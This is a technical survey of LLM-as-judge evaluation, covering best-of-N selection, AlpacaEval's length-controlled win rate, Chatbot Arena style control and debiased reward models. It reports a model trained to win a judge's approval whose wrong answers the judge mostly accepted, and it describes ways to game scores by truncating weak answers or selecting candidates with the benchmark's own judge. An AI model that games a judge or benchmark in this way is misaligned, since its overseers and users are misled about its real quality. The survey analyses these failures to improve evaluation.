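Zhou's remedy is to have the judge solve the problem and write down its own solution before comparing it with the candidate. When answers are numbers, a judge that settles on its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers.

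Telling a judge to solve the problem itself doesn't reliably stop it from accepting wrong answers. On 128 school mathematics questions, Zhou tested a judge on wrong answers from a model trained to win that judge's approval. When told to solve each problem independently and reject answers if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of them. When it had to write "My answer" and a value before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, even though the candidate answer was visible throughout. Zhou concludes that the judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a candidate answer biased its own solution towards that answer.

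Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so in the code experiment the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm instead. The 8-billion-parameter judge's gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. A 14-billion-parameter judge had almost the same gap, 0.225. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637, and to 0.664 when it had to write a complete program. Its solutions were mostly wrong. The same model had written the candidates, so its solutions probably often contained the same errors, which would have made wrong candidates look correct.

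A smaller gap means the judge's acceptance rate is a better guide to accuracy. It doesn't necessarily mean the selected programs are better, because a judge can narrow the gap by rejecting more programs. The remedy makes inflated scores easier to detect, but a correct program can be selected only if the candidates include one.

### Multiple-choice questions, where selection helped

Selection worked much better in Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. The researchers collected candidate answers, each with its reasoning, for 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five difficult benchmarks covering science, medicine, reasoning and other subjects. They assembled 81,390 pools of eight candidates. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and ranked the candidates.

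| Way of choosing from eight candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.53% |
| Most common answer | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Vote in which higher-ranked candidates count for more | 70.82–70.95% |

Ji and colleagues mainly compare the judge with majority voting. The judge's first choice beat the vote by 6.0 points on questions where fewer than 12.5% of all the model's attempts were correct, and by 7.9 points where the share was between 12.5% and 62.5%. Where the share was higher than 62.5%, the judge did 3.2 points worse than the vote. Its advantage also shrank as the number of candidates grew, from 13.5 points with two to nothing measurable with fourteen or sixteen.

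On AlpacaEval, a random pick is the more relevant baseline, because sixteen different cover letters have no majority answer. The judge's first choice was 26.5 points more accurate than a random candidate, so a judge can improve content substantially. Ordinary best-of-N sampling would probably gain less, because the researchers varied the prompts to encourage reasoning about different plausible options. This gives the judge a wider range of answers to choose from and may lower the accuracy of a random pick.

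The judge also appears to have used the reasoning. In 713 pools where wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, it ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one 68.4% of the time. When Ji and colleagues paired each answer with another candidate's reasoning, the rate fell to 48.2%, about chance. A judge that relied only on length and formatting would have been less affected by the mismatch between reasoning and answer.

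The judge was less reliable on questions that the answering model usually got wrong. When the answering model was almost never right, the judge ranked wrong candidates above correct ones more often than not. A scarcity of correct answers does not fully explain this, because the judge still did worse on the harder questions when every pool had two correct and six wrong candidates. The hardest questions, where a good selector would be most valuable, also produced the most convincing wrong answers.

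### Why one judge improved accuracy and the other didn't

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. Zhou's main judge had 1.7 billion parameters and accepted or rejected one program at a time, so the final choice among accepted programs was random. Ji and colleagues used a more capable model, which ranked all the candidates together.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much ties can weaken best-of-N selection. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, which resemble AlpacaEval's prompts more than code or exam questions do. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but the judge used only about twenty values, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 66.5% of the time.

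To measure success, Landesberg calculates how much of the possible gain the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best candidate} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

Zero means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best answer. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Within a single prompt, its scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference scores. The correlation across all the answers was 0.47, which could make the judge look good enough for selection. As with Zhou's programs, the judge was much better at identifying which prompts had good answers than at identifying the best answer to a prompt.

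On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 recovered 61.2% of the possible gain when it compared the answers directly, but only 21.1% when it scored each one separately. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which somewhat inflates both figures. Landesberg warns that the improvement from direct comparison doesn't always carry over to choosing from four answers.

AlpacaEval's judge falls between these two methods. Its probabilities should make ties rare, but it compares each candidate only with the baseline's answer, not with other candidates. The study also took its reference scores from the released data instead of having experts check the answers, and those scores may reward style as well as content.

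*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a related weakness. Judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to find the one verified result among several flawed alternatives than when they compared it with only one. Some of that decline is unavoidable. A judge that picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, with independent mistakes, will rank the best answer above four others only 41% of the time. A judge's accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well it chooses from sixteen candidates.

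### Judge scores and tests of knowledge

Feuer and colleagues also compared judge preferences with objective tests. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers and separate scores for world knowledge, instruction-following and safety.

They then took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, and compared their scores before and after DPO. The preference data for DPO came from UltraFeedback in all three cases. The judge score in the table is from Arena-Hard-Auto.

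| Dataset for fine-tuning | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge preferred all three models after DPO, but their world knowledge fell slightly, by more than the 0.5-point margin of error. Instruction-following changed by less than its margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved, but noticeably only for the Magpie model. That model's judge score more than doubled, putting it above a version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to long, didactic and blandly polite answers.

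Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models and found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. They conclude that judge preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of quality, but eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

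The DPO comparison shows that a judge's score can rise a lot without the model's knowledge improving. The fall in knowledge is less relevant to best-of-N sampling because sampling doesn't change the model. A developer could run SOS-Bench on the whole system, using the same selector for every question, to find out whether selection makes the answers more or less accurate.

### What carries over to AlpacaEval

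The code and mathematics experiments show that a judge can select answers with serious errors of content, but not that formatting misled it. Zhou describes the accepted programs as cleanly structured but wrong. In the separate training experiment on school mathematics, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter, so a preference for length can't explain why it accepted them. Even if a developer removed every effect of style from an AlpacaEval score, the judge could still favour a confident explanation that contains a mistake.

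How often this happens depends on how often the model is wrong, and Zhou chose conditions in which the model made many mistakes. When a similar model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was right 89% of the time, and even training it to score well with the judge left the gap slightly below zero. A current model probably makes few outright errors on AlpacaEval's mostly simple prompts, which limits both the harm selection can do and how much it can improve accuracy.

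Unit tests and exact matching will not work for AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, and Zhou leaves extending the commit-first method to such prompts for future work. The judge could write down what a good answer should contain before seeing any candidates, but an excellent poem or cover letter may not resemble the judge's plan. Many of the prompts ask for information, however, and experts can check the facts in those answers even if they disagree about the best wording.

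A rubric is another way to check open-ended content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use medical and scientific questions that each come with a weighted list of criteria. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{criterion } k \text{ is met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The study reports that best-of-N selection with a judge improved the answers. This is the most relevant positive result for open-ended prompts, because a criterion can require a specific fact, which formatting can't supply.

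The study's main weakness is that language models also did the checking. The evaluator is GPT-OSS-120B, and one of the judges is the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which may favor the same kinds of answers. If the selecting judge also uses the evaluator's rubric, it can select answers that meet the same requirements the evaluator will check. Selection would then show that a judge can find answers that satisfy a known list of requirements, which is easier than finding good answers to AlpacaEval's prompts without such a list.

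### The missing experiment

In published work, no one appears to have applied best-of-N sampling to AlpacaEval's prompts, removed differences in style, and asked experts whether the content improved. Existing studies suggest how such a test could be done.

A researcher would have a current model write sixteen answers to each of the 805 instructions. A selector would choose one of the sixteen, and the researcher would draw another at random as a control. Running this with two selectors, a replacement for AlpacaEval's retired judge and a reward model trained only on human preferences, would also show whether a selector closely tied to the judge chooses answers with worse content.

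The selector should choose from the original answers, as it would in practice. An editor would then rewrite both the selected answer and the control in plain prose and the same tone, cutting repetition but keeping every claim. A second editor would check that the substance had not changed. Forcing both answers to the same length would be a mistake, because a fuller answer needs more words. Once the filler is gone, most of the remaining difference in length should come from content, and the experts can decide whether the extra material is correct and useful.

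The experts would not know which answer the selector had chosen, and they would have time to look things up. They would record factual errors and important omissions before giving an overall preference. For code requests, the researcher could run tests instead. The researcher needs to report results for poems and other creative work separately, since removing the style from a poem removes much of what the user asked for.

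The judge would compare each pair twice, before and after rewriting. Suppose it preferred the selected answer in 85% of the original pairs and 65% of the rewritten ones, while the experts preferred it in 55% of the rewritten ones. The drop from 85% to 65% would be an estimate of how much style contributed. The difference between 65% and 55% would suggest that the judge also gave credit for content that the experts didn't find better, which is the failure that Zhou found in code.

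The benchmark is only just large enough to detect a 55% expert preference for the selected content. If that were the true rate, a researcher would need about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rate were 52%, they would need about 4,900. At fifteen minutes per pair, getting one expert opinion on every prompt would take about 200 hours of work, whereas a full round of ratings by *AlpacaFarm*'s crowd workers cost $242. The cost of hiring experts may be one reason why nobody seems to have done this.

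On a smaller set of prompts, the experts should rate all sixteen candidates so the researcher can calculate Landesberg's recovery rate. An expert preference close to 50% could mean that the selector missed better answers, or that the candidates were equally good, in which case no selector could have improved the content.

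## What correcting for length and style removes

Leaderboards use regression to correct scores for features such as length. They estimate from past verdicts how much a feature helps an answer win, then remove that amount from the score. AlpacaEval does this for length only, while Chatbot Arena also corrects for some formatting. Rewriting every answer in plain prose before judging it would also show how much style adds to a score, but it would be slow and expensive.

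### The length-control regression

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns the sum of three terms into a probability between 0 and 1.

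The model term, *θ_m* − *θ_b*, is the same for every prompt and measures how good the entry is overall compared with the baseline. The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function then keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this entry. In the instruction term, *γ_x* is the difficulty of prompt *x* for the baseline, and *ψ_m* − *ψ_b* is how much the entry's results depend on that difficulty.

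Dubois and colleagues estimate *γ_x* once from all the models on the leaderboard, and the other coefficients separately for each entry. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change anyone else's score. They then set the length term to zero and average over the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x=1}^{805}\text{logistic}\left((\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x + \theta_m - \theta_b\right)$$

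Suppose an entry has a model term of −0.5 and a *φ* of 0.9. On one prompt the instruction term is 0.2, and the entry's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.69. The three terms add up to 0.39, which gives the entry a 59.5% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the chance is 42.6%. If the answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its predicted chance would have been 27.2%, but the corrected figure would still be 42.6%.

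A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the entry and the baseline still turns 60% into 40%.

The method works only if some of an entry's answers are close to the baseline's in length. If every answer were longer by about the same large amount, the length term would hardly vary, and the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's overall quality.

### How well length control works

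Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared their scores with those from the standard prompt. Each arrow in the table points from the win rate to the length-controlled win rate (both in %).

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
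| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Across all the models tested, the standard deviation between the three prompts fell from 25% of the average score to 10%. Mixtral's score barely changed between prompts. Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail, enough to match GPT-4's score under the standard prompt. The remaining gain could be uncorrected bias, or the detailed answers could be better.

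Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test over a wider range of lengths in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's prompts under five different word limits, and compared those answers with its ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

| Requested length (words) | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
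| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

For answers of up to 800 words, length control shrinks the range of win rates from 50 points to about 10. The longest answers have a raw win rate only four points below that of the 600–800 word group, but their corrected score is 18 points lower. Hu and colleagues say that very long answers become less consistent, which may explain the small fall in the raw rate. The large fall in the corrected rate looks more like a failure of the regression, because nearly all of these answers are far longer than the baseline's, leaving few comparisons at equal length to guide the estimate.

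Dubois and colleagues also compared the corrected scores with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree in order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the result is still good evidence that length control doesn't damage the ranking as a whole. It is weaker evidence that the bias is gone, because Arena's voters also like long answers.

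A length correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut an entry's weak answers to a few characters and leave the strong ones at about the baseline's length. The entry then loses only when its answers are short, so a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then penalized large values of the length coefficient *φ*, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

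A developer could use best-of-N sampling to produce a milder version of the same pattern without truncating any responses, by submitting the shortest candidate wherever none seemed likely to win. Dubois and colleagues tested only truncation, so it isn't known how much this would raise the score.

Simpler corrections were also considered. One averages the win rate on prompts where the entry is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. This score had a correlation of 0.95 with Arena, but truncation raised it by 40.8 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It had a correlation of 0.96, and truncation raised it by 3.6 points, less than it raised the regression's score.

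### What selection can still gain

Two best-of-16 entries, Snorkel's and Samba-CoE-v0.2, were among the top fifteen on the leaderboard in March 2024. Selection raised Snorkel's win rate by 4.6 points and its length-controlled win rate by 3.6. It raised Samba-CoE-v0.2's win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and its length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%. In both cases, about three quarters of the gain remained after length control.

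Some of what remained could be due to formatting or tone, because the regression has no term for bold text, lists or an eager opening. If selection increases the amount of bold text in an entry's answers and the judge prefers bold text, the entry wins more often at any given length, and the model term rises as it would if the content had improved.

In the earlier example with sixteen candidates, quality had a variance of 1 and bias a variance of 4, and selection raised the score by 3.95 points, of which 0.79 was quality. If half of the bias variance comes from length and half from other style features that are independent of length, a perfect length correction removes 1.58 points of the gain. Quality then makes up a third of the remaining 2.37 points, up from a fifth before the correction.

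A developer who knows about the correction can raise the corrected gain to 3.06 (1.02 from quality and 2.04 from style) by selecting on the judge's score with the length effect removed. Length control therefore encourages developers to select both better content and more of the style it doesn't correct for.

Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include other features. AlpacaEval's maintainers never added any to the official score.

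### Is length a bias or a sign of information?

Hu and colleagues object that length control removes something readers want. They divide the quality of an answer, as the judge sees it, into two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H$$

*D* is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity and doesn't depend on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. It is measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction.

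Researchers tested whether the judge rewards length in itself by pasting each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times in a row. The longer answers contained nothing new, and their win rate against the single version fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones, although all had about the same entropy as ordinary answers. When the researchers asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

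These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but they don't show that every extra word the judge rewards is informative. Entropy measures how varied a text is, and a varied text can still be useless. In Soumik's later test, where the longer answers were mostly filler, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly preferred them.

Hu and colleagues then wrote a three-sentence prompt that asks for a richly detailed answer in which every part is relevant and logical. It raised the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo from 50% to 70.16%, Llama 3 70B from 34.3% to 56.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 15.5% to 29.9%. The gains for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama were larger than the largest published gain from best-of-N sampling, even though each model generated only one answer per task.

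To measure how much of this was due to length, a version of the benchmark called AdapAlpaca replaces the fixed baseline with five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers, one for each of the word ranges above. The judge compares each answer with the baseline answer from the same range. Twenty-five researchers and professionals in the technology industry also compared the answers, with five people rating each pair. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts.

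| Prompt | Standard baseline: people | Judge | Length-controlled | Matched baseline: people | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled rate is meant to predict verdicts at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with people's verdicts against the matched baseline, where the gaps are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable. The length-controlled rate does differ from the human rate in the same comparison by 7 to 24 points, but the raters saw answers of different lengths.

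The detailed and logical answers scored no better than ordinary ones on the length-controlled win rate, yet people preferred them 58.9% of the time when the lengths were similar. This is still a serious error, because the regression seems to have removed a real improvement along with the effect of length.

Length control may also give short answers too much credit. Llama 3 70B's concise answers scored 25.7% under length control, but 7.2% when people compared them with the length-matched baseline. Some of this gap may come from the matching, though, because the length ranges are 200 words wide and a 40-word answer can still be compared with a 150-word one.

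About eight of the prompt's twenty points remained at matched length, and the other twelve came with the extra words. People also valued many of those words, since they preferred the new answers more often against the standard baseline than against the length-matched one. But on one AlpacaEval prompt, which asks whether a short tweet is offensive, people preferred an answer of about 200 words to one of about 600, while GPT-4 preferred the longer one.

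Matching lengths also reduced the measured benefit of preference training. DPO raised the raw win rates of three Tulu 2 models by 4.7 to 8.3 points, and their length-matched win rates by 3.2 to 7.0 points. So most of the improvement from DPO remained after matching, just as most of the best-of-16 gains remained after the length correction.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns human votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength and the difference between two strengths gives the chance that one beats the other. In 2024 the site's operators added four style features to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headings, bold elements and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the model as

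$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

where *β* is a model's strength, *z_k* is the difference between the two answers on feature *k*, and *γ_k* is the effect of that feature on votes. Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values before the features are put on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

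When LMSYS included all four features in the regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. When it left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so these higher coefficients included some of the effect of length. Without the formatting features, the length coefficient rose only to 0.267, so a correction for length alone, like AlpacaEval's, probably removes little of the effect of formatting.

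The change in rank depended on which features LMSYS controlled for.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval's judge) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for length alone raises Claude 3 Opus by two places and lowers GPT-4o mini by two. Controlling for both length and formatting raises Claude 3 Opus by six places and lowers GPT-4o mini by five. The formatting control changed these ranks even though human voters gave formatting little weight. A judge like GPT-4 Turbo, which nearly always chose the bolded version when the words were the same, may give formatting more weight than those voters did.

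Arena has extended the list of features since then. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. In these votes, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did any model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a feature to the regression for each of these advantages.

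Style control also seems to have become the standard way to read the ranking. The *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, an independent tracker, describes the style-controlled text ranking of late October 2026 as the default view.

### Removing the bias from the selector

A correction can also go into the reward model that scores the answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, *r^A* for the quality of an answer and *r^D* for its formatting. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people or GPT-4 preferred. An additional loss pushes formatting out of the quality score:

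$$\mathcal{L}^{C} = \left|\rho(r^A, n)\right| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here *n* counts the bold words or list items in an answer and *ρ* is a correlation. The loss is smallest when *r^A* is unrelated to the amount of formatting and *r^D* follows it closely. After training, *r^A* serves alone as the reward. (One sentence in the paper names *r^D* as the reward used for evaluation, which is probably a slip.)

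Bold text was so rare in the training data that many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs that contained formatting and skipping the extra loss for the rest. They tested the result on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, after removing pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

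| Reward model | Chooses bold version | Chooses list version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted answers deleted from the data | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the formatted answers also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the training pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Giving the model two outputs almost eliminated the preference with no clear loss of accuracy. A developer who used the two-output model to select answers would still get formatted ones when their content was better, but the formatting itself would not raise their scores.

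Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to rank eight models on AlpacaEval's prompts. The ordinary one ranked Llama 3.1 405B first, Llama 3 70B second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. It put GPT-4 Turbo last, below even Llama 3 8B. The corrected one ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, and Llama 3 70B dropped to fifth and Llama 3 8B to last. But another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with a method called WPO, still ranked above GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their reward model, which is built on Llama 3, favours answers from its own family.

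*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the scores of an existing reward model without training a new one. For each answer, it fits a line to the rewards of other answers of similar length, weighting the closest in length most heavily. The line gives the expected reward at that length, which is subtracted from the answer's original reward to get the calibrated one. If 300-word answers average 2.0, one that scores 2.4 gets a calibrated reward of 0.4. If 600-word answers average 2.6, one that scores 2.7 gets only 0.1, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

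AlpacaEval's default score no longer rewards length, so a contestant has a good reason to calibrate a selector for length. A selector that still favors longer responses will choose some of them partly for their length, which doesn't improve the score. The contestant has no such reason to remove a selector's preference for bold text if the judge shares that preference.

### Regularised best-of-N

Other methods leave the reward model alone and change the rule for choosing among candidates. Regularised best-of-N, proposed in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), adds a second term to the selector's score. In general form, the rule is

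$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{i \le N}\left[s(x, z_i) - \lambda\, p(x, z_i)\right]$$

where *p* is a penalty, for instance on answers unlike those the model usually gives, and *λ* sets its strength. Ichihara and colleagues show that such penalties amount to planning for the worst case. The rule picks the answer that would still do well if the selector's scores were wrong in the most damaging way within some limit. They also propose a simple version based on the length of the answer, which did better in their experiments than the earlier variants. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead makes the choice partly random, with a temperature that controls how strongly high scores are favoured.

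A contestant who selects answers with AlpacaEval's own judge gains nothing from these methods, because any penalty that changes the choice lowers the score. A contestant who selects with a different reward model could benefit from some regularisation, because the judge may not share that model's mistakes, but would then choose *λ* to maximise the judge's score rather than the quality of the answers.

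### Unlisted features and lost merit

A regression can correct only for features that someone has thought of and measured. Arena, for example, added each new feature after another bias was discovered. Debiased reward models have the same problem. OffsetBias, a version of the FsfairX reward model retrained to remove several other biases, still chose the bold version in 77.5% of Zhang and colleagues' stripping tests. Its preference for lists was stronger than FsfairX's, at 84% compared with 68.5%.

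Adding more features to the correction can reduce the problem but not solve it. The correction's maintainers have to identify the features that raise the judge's scores, while a developer who selects outputs with that judge will favor those features without knowing what they are. Some judging errors also have no surface feature to correct for. If a judge accepts a wrong program because it made the same mistake itself, the judging procedure has to change, for example by having the judge write its own solution first.

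The objection that a correction can remove merit is just as well founded. In the worked example, *φ* was 0.9. Suppose 0.5 of that was bias and 0.4 came from useful detail that longer answers tend to contain. Removing only the bias would have lowered the answer's chance of winning from 59.5% to 50.1%. The regression lowers it to 42.6% because both effects rise with length and can't be separated using the verdicts alone. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Chen and colleagues make the same point about a positive tone, which may go with better answers.

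Unlike more votes of the same kind, an experiment that randomly changed the length or formatting of answers while keeping their content fixed could settle how to divide the 0.9. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this sort. Editing works well for bold text, which an editor can remove without changing the words. Length is harder because an editor who shortens an answer has to decide which sentences are padding, which is the question in dispute.

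## What a leaderboard rank shows when entries may have been selected

AlpacaEval scores an entry the same way whether or not the developer used best-of-N sampling to select its responses, and length control doesn't change that. A rank therefore means little unless the reader knows how the developer produced the entry.

### Ranking a model or ranking a system

Best-of-N sampling is a legitimate way to deploy a model. If a company generates sixteen answers for every customer and shows the best one, the score for selected answers is the one that describes its product. It can generate the sixteen in parallel, so customers needn't wait sixteen times as long. Leaderboards already rank systems that use extra computation. Arena's changelog lists Claude Opus 5 separately at "high" and "max" effort, and marks one GPT-5.6 entry with the name of the software harness that runs the model.

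The extra computation changes which comparisons are fair. In Cui and colleagues' test, choosing from sixteen answers brought UltraLM-13B's score to just below that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so if the answers are equally long, generating sixteen with the smaller model takes about three times as much computation as generating one with the larger model, even before the selector runs. This setup may still suit someone whose hardware can't hold the larger model.

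A selected entry's score misleads people who take it as the model's single-answer performance. Anyone who downloads the model and generates one answer per prompt will get weaker results, as with Snorkel's entry. A researcher comparing two training methods may also credit one of them with a gain that came from selection.

Selecting answers with AlpacaEval's own judge is harder to justify in a product. The official comparison needs a baseline answer, and a customer's prompt doesn't come with one. The developer would have to run the baseline model too, but OpenAI has retired it. Even with a substitute, customers would pay for sixteen answers to get the one that best fits the judge's preferences, including those they don't share.

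### The rules on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Arena

Contributors to AlpacaEval score their own entries. According to the documentation on PyPI, they run the model and the judge, then send the maintainers a pull request (a proposed change to the project's files) with the model's configuration, its answers, the judge's verdicts and the new leaderboard line. Contributors who generated the answers with other software leave the configuration's generating function empty. The instructions set no limit on the number of candidates and include no request to report it.

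An entry can earn a "verified" label if a core maintainer regenerates the answers and repeats the evaluation. The maintainers offer this only to models in the top five, and only once per model. Verification rules out invented answers and replaces a lucky run with a new one. But the maintainer runs the developer's script. If that script calls a service that generates sixteen answers and returns the best, the maintainer's score will also reflect that selection.

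The last official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024, according to the software vendor Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, and its five highest non-adversarial entries are all unverified community submissions. For two of the top three, neither the entry's name nor the name of the model behind it shows how much computation was used. The leader's name, "SelfMoA + gemma-2-9b-it-WPO-HB", is more informative and suggests a mixture of agents, a system that combines several draft answers into one. Its length-controlled win rate is 78.54%, compared with 76.73% for the Gemma model alone, and the raw win rates are 77.59% and 77.83%. Because both versions are on the leaderboard, readers can see that the larger system scored 1.8 points higher on the length-controlled measure and no higher on the raw one.

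Submission rules for Arena-Hard-Auto are hard to find, but its design allows the same kind of selection as AlpacaEval's. Its prompts are public and its judge is a language model, so a developer can score every candidate before choosing what to submit.

On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors write the prompts and vote on the answers, so a developer can't test sixteen candidate answers on the person who will vote. To use best-of-N sampling, the provider would have to run a selector on every request. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admits only "first-party foundation models" that are generally available to the public, and requires an entry's API to stay open for at least 30 days after launch. It has no rule on computation per answer, so a provider could enter a service that uses best-of-N sampling internally if it offered the same service to the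 public.

The first-party condition probably excludes systems that an outside team builds around another company's model. The condition is recent, as the 30 April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, doesn't contain it. Under that version, providers could also choose a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's prompt).

### Choosing the best of several versions

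A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This is realistic for AlpacaEval, whose documentation gives standard errors of 0.7 to 1.7 points for the models on its short version 1 leaderboard. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version appears on average 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points better than it is.

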